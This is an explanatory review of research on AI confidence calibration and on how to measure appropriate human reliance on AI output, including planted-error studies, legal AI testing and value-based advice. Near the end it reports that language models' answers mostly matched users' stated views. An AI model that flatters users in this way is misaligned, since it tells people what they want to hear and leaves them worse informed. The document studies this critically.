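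### Two models that are each right 80 times

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, explain how to calculate it. The researcher sorts a model's answers into bins by confidence, then takes

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|.

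Suppose two models each answer 100 yes-or-no questions and get 80 right. The flat model reports 80% confidence every time. The varying model reports 70% on the 80 answers it gets right and 60% on the 20 it gets wrong.

| | Flat model | Varying model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.36 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.160 | 0.144 |
| – calibration term (lower is better) | 0 | 0.144 |
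| – resolution (higher is better) | 0 | 0.160 |
| AUC | 0.5 | 1 |

The flat model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding when to follow it. The varying model has an ECE of 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36, which is very bad, yet anyone who knows that 60% means "wrong" can catch all its mistakes. (The ECE also depends on the bins. If the researcher put 60% and 70% in the same bin, the varying model's ECE would be only 0.12.)

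The varying model has perfect metacognitive sensitivity because all its right answers have higher confidence than its wrong ones. A common measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Real systems fall between the two models. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), language models mostly score between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions.

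The Brier score combines calibration and sensitivity. It is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If p is the model's overall accuracy, then

Brier score = calibration term − resolution + p(1 − p).

The calibration term is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy at each level of confidence. Resolution is the average squared gap between the accuracy at each level and p, so it is zero if the model is equally accurate at every level. (Forecasters often call the calibration term "reliability", although a high value is bad.)

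The varying model has a slightly better Brier score. If it reported 60% on its right answers and 50% on its wrong ones, it would be just as useful to someone who knew the cutoff, but its score would be 0.178, worse than the flat model's. We therefore can't tell from a Brier score which model would help a person more.

That depends on what the person knows. If the person in the running example gets her advice from the varying model and has learned the cutoff, she can follow its answer at 70% and choose the opposite at 60%, which gets all 100 cases right. If she takes the percentages at face value and thinks she is right 75% of the time, she will keep all her own answers and get 70 right. With the flat model, the same belief would lead her to follow the AI every time and get 80 right.

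A developer could fix the varying model by relabelling 70% as 100% and 60% as 0%, but no relabelling would help the flat model. *Beyond Accuracy* makes the same point about real systems, where developers can often correct calibration afterwards but typically have to change the model or its training to improve sensitivity. For example, Nizri and colleagues recalibrated a model that predicts rain and reduced its ECE from 0.089 to 0.008, while its accuracy stayed at about 80%.

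### Calibrated models and calibrated users

A user can also be calibrated, in the sense that she expects an answer to be right about as often as such answers really are. Either the model or the user can be calibrated without the other:

| | User calibrated | User miscalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| **Model calibrated** | It reports 90% and is right 90% of the time, and she expects 90% | It reports 90% and is right 90% of the time, but she expects 80% |
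| **Model miscalibrated** | It reports 90% but is right 70% of the time, and she has learned to expect 70% | It reports 90% but is right 70% of the time, and she expects 90% |

People can learn to correct for a miscalibrated model. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's verdict on which colour was more common and its confidence. Participants judged whether the AI was right and then learned the answer. The colours were in fact equally common, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time, and each participant saw one of four versions:

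| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Participants with the overconfident AI believed 62% of its wrong answers at first, but only 19% by the end. Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of participants were still no more than 60% accurate in the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

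The "standard" AI wasn't calibrated either. The formula that generated its confidence implies that it was right about 96% of the time when it reported 60%. So the experiment shows that people can learn what a model's percentages mean, but not how they would have done with a calibrated model. The task was also unusually easy to learn, because participants got feedback after every trial and the AI's confidence separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly. Someone who rarely finds out whether the AI was right would probably stay miscalibrated for much longer.

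Nizri and colleagues tested whether calibrating a model changes how much people trust it and how closely they follow its predictions. In one experiment, 150 people saw predictions of rain and said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people decided whether to approve loans. Each person saw 20 cases with one version of the predictions. People trusted the calibrated model no more than the uncalibrated one, and their decisions followed the two models' predictions about equally closely. This is not very surprising, since an average error of 9 percentage points in a model's confidence would be hard to notice in 20 cases.

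They also tried a deliberately miscalibrated version. According to prospect theory, a psychological theory of choice under risk, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. If people treat a reported 90% as 80%, the system can report 90% when the calibrated probability is 80%. Decisions followed these adjusted predictions significantly more closely than they followed the calibrated ones, but trust again didn't differ.

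The higher correlation that Nizri and colleagues measured between predictions and decisions doesn't prove that the decisions were better. More extreme predictions can raise a correlation even if people respond to each percentage point exactly as before. That can't fully explain the increase, because the correlation was lower when people saw similar percentages with random outcomes. But a bank would want to know whether its staff approved better loans, which the correlation doesn't measure.

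### Confidence that people use without benefit

An early experiment shows why people may gain nothing from calibrated confidence even when they respond to it sensibly. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), 72 people predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They practised on 20 cases with feedback, then judged 40 more, spread evenly over five bands of AI confidence from 50% to 100%. In each case they made their own prediction, then chose between it and the AI's. Half the participants saw how many times out of 10 the AI was right about similar people, and the researchers had checked that these figures were accurate.

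Participants who didn't see the AI's confidence switched to its prediction about equally often at every confidence level. Those who saw it switched more often when it was above 80%. The pattern was the same for participants who had to decide whether to use the AI's prediction without seeing it. Zhang and colleagues call this trust calibration, though they measured reliance.

However, showing confidence made no significant difference to final accuracy. The AI was right in 75% of cases and participants alone in 65%, and the AI was more accurate than they were at every confidence level. Someone who knew only the AI's confidence should therefore have followed its answer every time. When the AI's confidence was low, participants' own answers were no more accurate than the AI's, and when its confidence was high, participants mostly agreed with it already. Each combination of conditions had only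 nine participants, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

To use a calibrated percentage well, a person also needs to know how likely she is to be right on the same case. When the AI reports 60%, she should follow it if her own chance of being right is 55%, but not if it is 70%.

### When calibrated confidence misleads

Calibrated confidence can even mislead a sensible person. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that this can happen when the person has information the AI lacks.

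Suppose a doctor and an AI assess 200 patients. The doctor considers the disease likely or unlikely, and the AI reports a 30% or 70% chance of it. The table shows how many patients are ill:

| | AI reports 30% | AI reports 70% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Doctor thinks illness unlikely | 12 of 50 (24%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Doctor thinks illness likely | 18 of 50 (36%) | 68 of 80 (85%) |
| **All patients** | **30 of 100** | **70 of 100** |

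The AI is perfectly calibrated, and the doctor's opinion is informative too. But among the patients she thinks are probably healthy, those with the higher AI score are less likely to be ill. Perhaps the AI mistakes old scars for disease, and she recognises the scars.

If a further test is worthwhile whenever the chance of illness exceeds 15%, she should test everyone except the 20 patients in the top right cell. She would then test a patient when the AI reports 30% but not a similar patient when it reports 70%. No one who takes a higher percentage as a stronger reason to test would do that.

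Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez therefore propose a further requirement, human-alignment. If the doctor and the AI are both at least as confident of illness in one group of patients as in another, illness must be at least as common in the first group. One way to achieve this is multicalibration, which here means calibrating the AI separately for each level of the doctor's confidence. In the example, the AI would report 24% and 10% for the patients in the top row, and 36% and 85% for those in the bottom row. The doctor could then simply test every patient for whom the AI's confidence is above 15%. The drawback is that the AI needs the doctor's confidence as an input before it can report its own.

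The proof shows that misleading cases exist, not that they are common. To look for them in practice, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed 15,063 predictions by 471 people on four tasks. People using the AI outperformed the AI alone on only one task, recognising cities, which was also the best aligned.

The other tasks fit the theory less well. Alignment was worst when people predicted incomes, but their AUC, which here measures how well they separated high earners from the rest, was 79.9%, almost matching the AI's 80.0%. When people dated paintings, alignment was much better, yet they scored 82.0% against the AI's 86.7%. The authors advise caution because the tasks differed in other ways and nobody had varied alignment within a task.

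### Testing alignment with a card game

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez varied human-alignment in a later experiment, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025). They recruited 703 people. About 400 took part in the main comparison, and the rest supplied data for adjusting the AI. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw the AI's estimate of the probability that the card was red and could change their guess.

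In three groups, the AI was calibrated by design. The researchers varied its alignment with participants by changing which cards the participants saw. In the least aligned group, the visible cards were biased towards the AI's estimate.

When their first guess was wrong (it didn't match the pile's majority colour), participants in the two better-aligned groups ended with the right colour at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the least aligned group. Ranking the groups by ECE would have put the least aligned group first, because its measured ECE was 0.036, compared with 0.055 and 0.090 in the other two.

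Alignment may not be the main reason for this difference, though. When the visible cards resemble the AI's estimate and mislead a participant, the AI will often agree with her, so it can't correct her. The researchers also calculated the best score possible for someone who treats higher confidence as stronger evidence, and it barely differed between the groups.

A cleaner test comes from a fourth group, which saw cards chosen in the same way as in the least aligned group, but with the AI's percentages adjusted by multicalibration. The adjustment raised the share of correct final guesses by only about 2 percentage points, both for people who had started with the right colour and for those who hadn't. The evidence was strong for the first improvement and weak for the second. Better alignment seems to help, but much less than the 15-point difference suggests.

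Alignment might matter more to people who are still learning how to use an AI. Suppose someone distinguishes 4 levels of her own confidence and the AI reports 11 levels. Without alignment, she may have to learn the best choice separately for each of the 44 combinations. With perfect alignment, she has to learn only 4 cutoffs, one for each level of her own confidence, and should act on the AI's estimate when the level it reports is above the cutoff.

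Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, make this precise. They measure regret, the total a learner loses over T decisions compared with someone who knew the best rule from the start. If H and B are the numbers of confidence levels for the person and the AI, then regret grows as follows:

without alignment, in the worst case: at least in proportion to √(H × B × T)

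with perfect alignment: at most in proportion to √(H × T × log T).

The second expression doesn't contain B, so a more finely graded AI confidence scale no longer makes learning harder. In data from two earlier experiments, an algorithm that assumed perfect alignment could learn faster than one that didn't, even when alignment was imperfect. These results are about algorithms that receive the correct outcome after every decision. People may learn differently, and a doctor who sends a patient home may never find out whether that was the right decision.

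### When a less accurate model helps more

To show when a less accurate AI can help a person more, *Beyond Accuracy* derives a formula for her accuracy with the AI's help. In its simplest version, a person is right with probability h on every case and follows the AI only when its confidence is above the best cutoff. Let p be the AI's accuracy, F₁ the share of its right answers that fall below the cutoff, and F₀ the share of its wrong answers that do. Her final accuracy is then

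p(1 − F₁) + h[pF₁ + (1 − p)F₀].

The first part comes from the AI's right answers that she follows, and the second from the cases where she keeps her own answer. An AI with better metacognitive sensitivity has a lower F₁ and a higher F₀, so she rejects fewer of its right answers and more of its wrong ones.

An experiment tested the theory with 110 people, who watched moving dots of four colours and chose the most common colour. They rated their confidence, saw the answer and confidence of one of five AIs, and could then change their choice. Each person did 100 trials and learned the correct answer after each one. The last column shows what the formula predicts for someone who is right 55% of the time without the AI, the average for all participants.

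| AI's accuracy | AI's AUC | Person before advice | Person after advice | Predicted |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 77% |

The AI in the last row was no more accurate than the participants who used it, but they did significantly better than participants who used the first three AIs, which were right 66% of the time. By the formula, the best cutoff excludes about 95% of this AI's wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. This gives an accuracy of 0.55 × 0.95 + 0.55 × (0.55 × 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.95), or about 77%.

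The last two rows don't show that accuracy stops mattering once sensitivity is high. The formula predicts a difference of about 5 percentage points between those two AIs, but each group had only 21 to 23 people, and those with the less accurate AI happened to be 4 points better before they saw any advice.

The advantage also depends on the person's own ability. If she is only guessing, she should always follow the AI, so only its accuracy matters. An AUC of 0.99 is also far above the language models' 0.70 to 0.85, so a developer who gave up 11 points of accuracy for a realistic gain in sensitivity might well make users worse off.

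### What people learn about their own confidence

A display can also affect reliance by changing how sure people are of themselves. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices looked at pictures of white blood cells and estimated the probability that the cells were cancerous. They first did this with feedback, then practised with an AI that was right 94% of the time, and finally worked without either. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate model. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, which were mostly close to 0% or 100%, and a third saw only its verdicts.

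Only the group shown the cautious, badly calibrated probabilities became better calibrated. The calibration term of the Brier score fell from 0.063 to 0.041 for this group and barely changed for the others. All three groups became slightly more accurate, by similar amounts, so the cautious display seems to have made people's estimates less extreme without making them noticeably better at recognising cancerous cells.

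The novices were about 70% accurate at first, so they would have been wrong to copy the near-certainty of a model that was right 94% of the time. But the cautious percentages would understate the AI's accuracy, and someone who took them at face value would trust it too little. A designer may therefore have to choose between a display that describes the model accurately and one that teaches users to be less sure of themselves.

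Chatbots add another difficulty because users often see a written explanation but no percentage showing the model's confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) compares a language model's internal confidence in its answers with users' confidence in them. The calibration gap is how much larger the calibration error is for users' confidence than for the model's. The discrimination gap is how much worse users' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones than the model's does, measured by AUC. When the researchers matched the type of explanation to the model's confidence, both gaps narrowed for all three models tested, but users generally remained worse calibrated than the models.

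## What is appropriate reliance when an output has no single right answer?

Most measures of reliance need an answer that is either right or wrong, and a person who either accepts or rejects it. But people also ask chatbots to write reports, programs and summaries, and to advise them about their jobs and families. A manager who asks for a report may keep two paragraphs, rewrite a third and delete the rest, so she neither accepts nor rejects the whole report.

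*Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, 2024), a Microsoft review of about 50 papers, points out that most research on appropriate reliance assumes that researchers know in advance which outputs are correct and that each output is entirely right or entirely wrong. Both assumptions can fail for generated text.

In *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues describe further difficulties. In a long conversation, it is hard to separate the person's contribution from the AI's, because a suggestion in the AI's second message may shape the person's tenth. The person also often has no first answer, since someone who asks for a draft usually hasn't written one. Without a first answer, researchers can't calculate RAIR, RSR or the switch fraction.

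Passi and colleagues think strategy-graded reliance suits generative AI better than outcome-graded reliance, because it depends only on whether the AI was expected to do better than the person. It can therefore be applied before anyone knows whether a particular output is right. But to form that expectation about essays, for example, someone must have compared the AI's earlier essays with the person's, which requires a way to grade them. Strategy-graded reliance also still treats each output as something to accept or reject whole.

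It is easier to measure how much of the AI's text a person uses. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the AI's draft into the final version. Like the agreement rate, this measures the amount of reliance but not whether it was appropriate. Someone who rewords every sentence but keeps a false figure would have a high edit distance, even though she relied completely on the AI for that figure.

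### Scoring each claim

One solution is to split the output into claims and score each one separately. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot about a child's medicine, and the answer contains eight true claims and two false ones. She deletes one of the false claims and copies the rest into a note for the babysitter. Here is how she compares with parents who edit the same answer differently:

| What the parent does | True claims kept | False claims caught | Share of the note that is true |
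|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Keeps everything | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 80% |
| Deletes one false claim | 8 of 8 | 1 of 2 | 89% |
| Deletes both false claims and two true ones | 6 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| Deletes everything | 0 of 8 | 2 of 2 | – |

Claim-level rates, which are acceptance rates calculated separately for right and wrong claims, distinguish between the first two parents. A researcher who scored the answer as a whole might say that both over-relied, because each used an answer that contained an error. Researchers also have to count the true claims a person deletes, because the last parent removed every error by throwing the whole answer away.

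But the rates are the same whichever error the parent catches. Suppose one false claim gives the wrong year for the medicine's approval, and the other gives twice the safe dose. If she deletes only the year, she has kept 8 of 8 true claims and caught 1 of 2 false ones, but her note could poison the child. Deleting only the dose gives the same rates and makes the note harmless, though the babysitter will have to ask her about the dose.

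The researcher could weight each error by the harm it might do. If the wrong year counts as 1 and the wrong dose as 100, fixing only the year removes about 1% of the potential harm, while fixing only the dose removes about 99%. The weights are a matter of judgement, but any sensible choice would lead to the same conclusion here.

It is also unclear what counts as one claim. "Give 10 ml every four hours" could be one claim or two. If both the amount and the interval are wrong and the researcher counts them separately, the parent who deleted only the year has caught one of three errors. The parts of an output may also depend on each other, especially in a program, where one wrong line in a hundred may stop the whole program from running. A summary with the same share of false sentences would still be nearly right.

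Claim-level scoring also can't detect what an answer leaves out. If all ten claims are true but the answer doesn't mention that the medicine is dangerous for children with asthma, a parent who keeps all ten gets a perfect score. Williams explains that this is a particular problem in legal work. A lawyer can look up every case an AI cites, but she would have to redo the research to find out whether it missed an important precedent.

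In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) scored reliance by paragraph. Their 180 participants used an AI assistant for three everyday decisions, such as buying earbuds or planning a trip to New York, each with three fixed requirements. The assistant's response had one paragraph for each requirement, and in two of the three responses, one paragraph broke its requirement. Scoring by paragraph is useful because a participant might ask for a different hotel but overlook that the restaurant doesn't serve lunch on Saturday.

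The assistant first asked half the participants two questions about their preferences. These participants spent less time reviewing the responses and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were also more likely to accept a faulty paragraph if one of the questions had been about the same part of the decision. Their general trust in the assistant was no higher than the other participants'.

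Participants may have been partly justified in reading less carefully, because the responses that followed the questions matched their preferences better. The experiment can't separate the effect of being asked questions from the effect of getting a more suitable response. But a paragraph that matched someone's preferences was no more likely to meet the fixed requirement, so participants had no good reason to check it less.

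### Planting errors

Zheng and colleagues put the errors into the responses themselves, so they knew what participants should have caught. In a pilot study, 6 of 21 people noticed when a response broke a stated requirement, but only 1 noticed when it contradicted its own source. The researchers left the second kind of error out of the main experiment because an error that hardly anyone catches can't reveal differences between groups.

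This is a reasonable way to compare groups, but the share of errors people catch depends heavily on which errors the researchers choose. The pilot participants caught 29% of the broken requirements but only 17% of all the planted errors. To estimate how many of an AI's mistakes people catch in real life, researchers should plant errors that resemble the AI's own, in realistic proportions.

Self-reports are a poor measure of how much people check AI output. In the main experiment, 143 of the 180 participants said they always or often compared options and checked details when they used AI. Results from the pilot, which had different participants, suggest that many such claims are too optimistic.

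In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted plausible misinformation in a chatbot's responses and measured how much of it affected people's finished work. Their 77 participants ranked items by how useful they would be for survival, summarised an article and planned a trip. They could catch the errors with common sense in the first task, by reading the article in the second, and by searching the web in the third.

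The researchers also recorded every click, scroll and keystroke, and looked for patterns associated with over-reliance. People whose work contained less misinformation tended to read the task carefully at the start and to edit text after pasting it. Those whose work contained more misinformation tended to copy whole sections and keep returning to the chatbot's responses. Some hesitated and asked the chatbot follow-up questions, but accepted the misinformation anyway.

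A developer could in principle use such patterns to warn people while they work. However, Liu and colleagues told participants to use the chatbot and set time limits too short to finish without it. A participant who pasted a section without checking it may have decided, perhaps rightly, to spend the time elsewhere. People with more time might behave differently.

Planted errors can also help estimate how many real errors a reviewer has missed. Suppose an editor catches 5 of 10 planted errors in a long report and also finds 3 real ones. If the real errors are as hard to spot as the planted ones, she has found about half of them, so about 3 remain. If the real ones are harder to spot, more than 3 remain.

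### Grading the finished work

Researchers can grade the whole product instead of counting errors. They might randomly assign people to write a report with or without an AI, then have judges grade the reports without knowing which were written with one. A third set of reports, written by the AI alone, would show whether the people added anything. Passi and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison as a practical test, with complementary performance as the standard.

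The judges may be misled by good writing, though. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a small study at a single institution, found that fluent language and citations can hide factual errors from people evaluating AI-generated text. Judges may also be grading something other than accuracy. Williams describes a study in which law professors generally preferred an AI's answers about contract law to those of other professors. They were choosing the better answer for students, so their preference doesn't show that the AI's answers were legally correct.

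Programs are easier to grade because researchers can run tests on them. Passi and colleagues report an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) in which parts of AI-generated code were highlighted. Highlighting the parts to which the model had assigned the lowest probability didn't help programmers. When the highlights instead marked the parts that programmers would probably need to edit, they finished faster and their code did better on the tests. But tests only catch the faults they were written to detect, so a program can pass them all and still have a security hole.

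Grading pieces of work individually can also miss effects on the whole collection. In another experiment that Passi and colleagues describe, people who used a language model to write advertisements stayed close to its first drafts, and their advertisements were less varied, though each might have been good by itself.

*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) compared work with and without an AI, although its tasks had correct answers. In the study, 134 industrial decision-makers answered questions about factory data using either a chatbot or a dashboard of charts with no AI. The chatbot made the work feel less demanding overall and sped up the easier tasks, but neither tool led to consistently more accurate decisions. The chatbot didn't give a recommendation that participants could accept or reject, so the researchers asked how willing they would be to rely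 on the system in future. This measures intended reliance rather than actual reliance. The chatbot could also have helped some people and misled others while leaving average accuracy similar.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest defining over-reliance and under-reliance by results. In their definition, someone over-relies if she relies on the AI and doesn't achieve the outcome she wanted. She under-relies if she doesn't rely on it and fails, when relying on it alone would have succeeded. This definition works without a single right answer, but it counts failures that had other causes as over-reliance. Suppose 75 out of 100 people write an acceptable report with an AI, and only 60 out of 100 manage it without one. By this definition, the 25 who failed with the AI over-relied on it. But if the AI helped 15 people and harmed nobody, all 25 would have failed without it too.

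### Measuring how people check

A researcher can also record how people check an AI's output, including whether they open its sources or run tests and how long they spend on it. This can reveal carelessness even when the output happens to be right.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) recorded whether people opened the sources an AI linked to. Their 308 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from a chatbot that was right half the time. Some of its answers came with an explanation, links to three sources, or both.

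| What came with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made participants more likely to accept the chatbot's answers, whether correct or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept correct answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. The study used questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly, so the chatbot's wrong answers often seemed more plausible than its correct ones. People would probably accept fewer wrong answers to ordinary questions.

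Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. For example, one said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave population figures that put the share at about half. Participants accepted 69.7% of the answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of the wrong answers with consistent ones. The contradictions arose by chance in only three questions, so other features of the questions may have contributed to the difference in acceptance.

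Although sources helped, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Participants were paid the same whatever they answered, so they had little reason to check. When they opened a source, they got 60.1% of the answers right, compared with 49.2% when sources were available but they didn't open any. The people who opened sources may have been more careful, though. And when the chatbot was wrong, 63% of the answers people gave after opening a source were still wrong, so a click doesn't show that someone read or understood the source.

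Asking the chatbot more questions is another way to check, but it may not help much. In an earlier study, Kim and colleagues encouraged 16 people using ChatGPT to question its answers. The participants changed their own answer in only 3 of 47 attempts, but became more confident in 19 and less confident in 8. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) classifies studies by whether they examine scepticism, verification or reliance. Keeping these separate is useful because someone can doubt an answer, question the chatbot about it and still use it.

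Time spent is also hard to interpret, because people can check answers faster with or without becoming less accurate. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked AI-generated answers against a document. Some had only the full document, some had a tool that found relevant passages, and some had a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. Both aids made people faster. People with the passages judged the answers about as well as people with the full document, but people with the explanations relied on the AI too much and were less accurate.

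The number of checks doesn't show whether people checked what mattered most. A parent who opens three sources about the medicine's approval date has checked more than a parent who opens one source about the dose, but she hasn't checked the dose, which matters more. A better measure would record which claims people check and compare these with the claims most likely to cause harm.

### A proposal for legal AI

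In law, the rules require this kind of proportionate checking, but lawyers lack the evidence to do it. Williams argues that legal institutions have responded with training, checklists and written policies. In a 2026 Mississippi case, Withers v. City of Aberdeen, a law firm's policy required lawyers to verify an AI tool's output, but one lawyer still filed documents with invented material. The policy didn't say how much checking the tool and the task required.

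Williams proposes that computer scientists and lawyers build a shared system for testing legal AI. It would report how often each tool makes each kind of mistake on a particular task, such as quoting a judgment or summarising a contract. Each result would include details such as the tool's version, the jurisdiction and the length of the documents, because a tool that summarises short contracts well may fail on a 500-page court record. Law firms could run the same tests on their own confidential files and decide what error rate to accept for each purpose.

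The software that lawyers use to find relevant documents during a lawsuit is a precedent for this. Experts label a sample of the documents, and researchers calculate what share of the relevant ones the software finds and what share of its selections are relevant. Courts have accepted this evidence for over a decade. Williams thinks such methods don't work for generated documents, because each one is unique. This seems too strong, since researchers can generate hundreds of briefs and count the invented cases in them, and the proposed failure rates would require something similar. The main difficulty is that a lawyer can't tell from a low average whether a particular brief contains an invented case.

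Software might find the errors for the lawyer. Williams cites an experiment by Patty Liu, Dominik Stammbach and Peter Henderson (2026), who planted errors in the citations of legal briefs and tested whether AI systems could find them. The system that caught the most errors found 83%, but more than half of its warnings were about correct citations. The systems reliably detected cases that don't exist, but not wrong page references or misleading descriptions of real cases. A lawyer who uses such a system therefore has to decide how much to rely on the checker, too.

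Checking can also use up the time that AI saves. If a lawyer can write a brief herself in six hours, but drafting it with AI takes one hour and checking the draft takes five, she saves no time. She might do better to use the AI only for parts she can check quickly, or not at all.

### Advice that depends on a person's values

Some questions have no correct answer for researchers to compare advice with. Suppose a mother asks an AI whether to accept a promotion or keep more time for her children. A researcher might judge the advice by how well it fits the mother's values, and call her reliance appropriate if she follows advice that fits them and rejects advice that doesn't.

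In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues distinguish between the decision an AI recommends and the reasons it gives. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to accept a promotion, and she values her family most, which favours turning it down. An AI could recommend turning it down because her children need her, which fits both her values and the decision they favour. It could make the same recommendation for a reason that matters less to her, such as the chance of a better job later. It could also appeal to her family but recommend the promotion, because the extra money would help them.

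The researchers measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and showed them eight such dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers. Participants chose which adviser they would want to ask:

| Adviser | Recommends what the person's values favour | Gives reasons based on those values | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---:|
| First | yes | yes | 31% |
| Second | yes | no | 29% |
| Third | no | yes | 40% |

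Park and colleagues conclude that people seeking advice prefer an adviser who shares their reasons but recommends a different decision. But participants may have ignored the reasons. Of the three advisers, the other two both recommended the same decision. If participants preferred that decision in 60% of cases, those two advisers would split the 60%, while the third would get all of the remaining 40%, which is almost exactly what happened. The researchers could test this by adding a fourth adviser who recommends the less favoured decision for reasons the person doesn't share.

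They also used the questionnaire to work out which decision each participant's values favoured, and didn't ask participants what they would do. Some of those who chose the third adviser may simply have agreed with its recommendation.

A more basic problem is that values often don't settle the decision. In all eight dilemmas, Park and colleagues used the same value to argue for each option. If caring about her family can justify both taking the promotion and turning it down, we can't decide which advice she should follow by asking which fits her values.

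Judging advice by how well it fits the user's values would also reward an AI for telling people what they want to hear. Passi and colleagues report a study in which more than 90% of language models' answers to philosophical questions matched the views users described when they introduced themselves. Someone about to make a mistake may need advice that challenges her priorities. As Benk and Sokol argue, people often work out what they want while making a decision, so there may be no settled values to match.

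The advice may also affect other people. If a manager who is prejudiced against older workers asks an AI which applicants to interview, advice that leaves out the older applicants may fit his values, but those applicants would have good reason to object.

People may not want an adviser to act for them, even when they can choose one that shares their values. Park and colleagues also asked participants to imagine six tasks, such as replying to an apology or choosing which charities to support. Participants rejected all three advisers in 12% of cases when they could consult one, and in 38% when the adviser would act on their behalf. They hadn't seen how the advisers would handle these tasks, which may have made some of them cautious.

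Ibrahim and colleagues suggest looking at later outcomes, such as whether people achieve their goals and how they feel weeks later. But if the woman takes the promotion and is happy a year later, nobody knows whether she would have been happier turning it down. Researchers could randomly give some people access to an AI adviser and compare how satisfied the two groups are later. This would show whether the advice helps on average, but not whether she was right to follow it.

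Fit with her values is more useful as a minimum requirement. Advice that never mentions her children ignores something she cares about, whichever option it recommends. Researchers can still check the factual claims in such advice one by one. If the AI tells her that the new job involves no travel and she takes the job for that reason, she has relied on a claim that is true or false regardless of her values.
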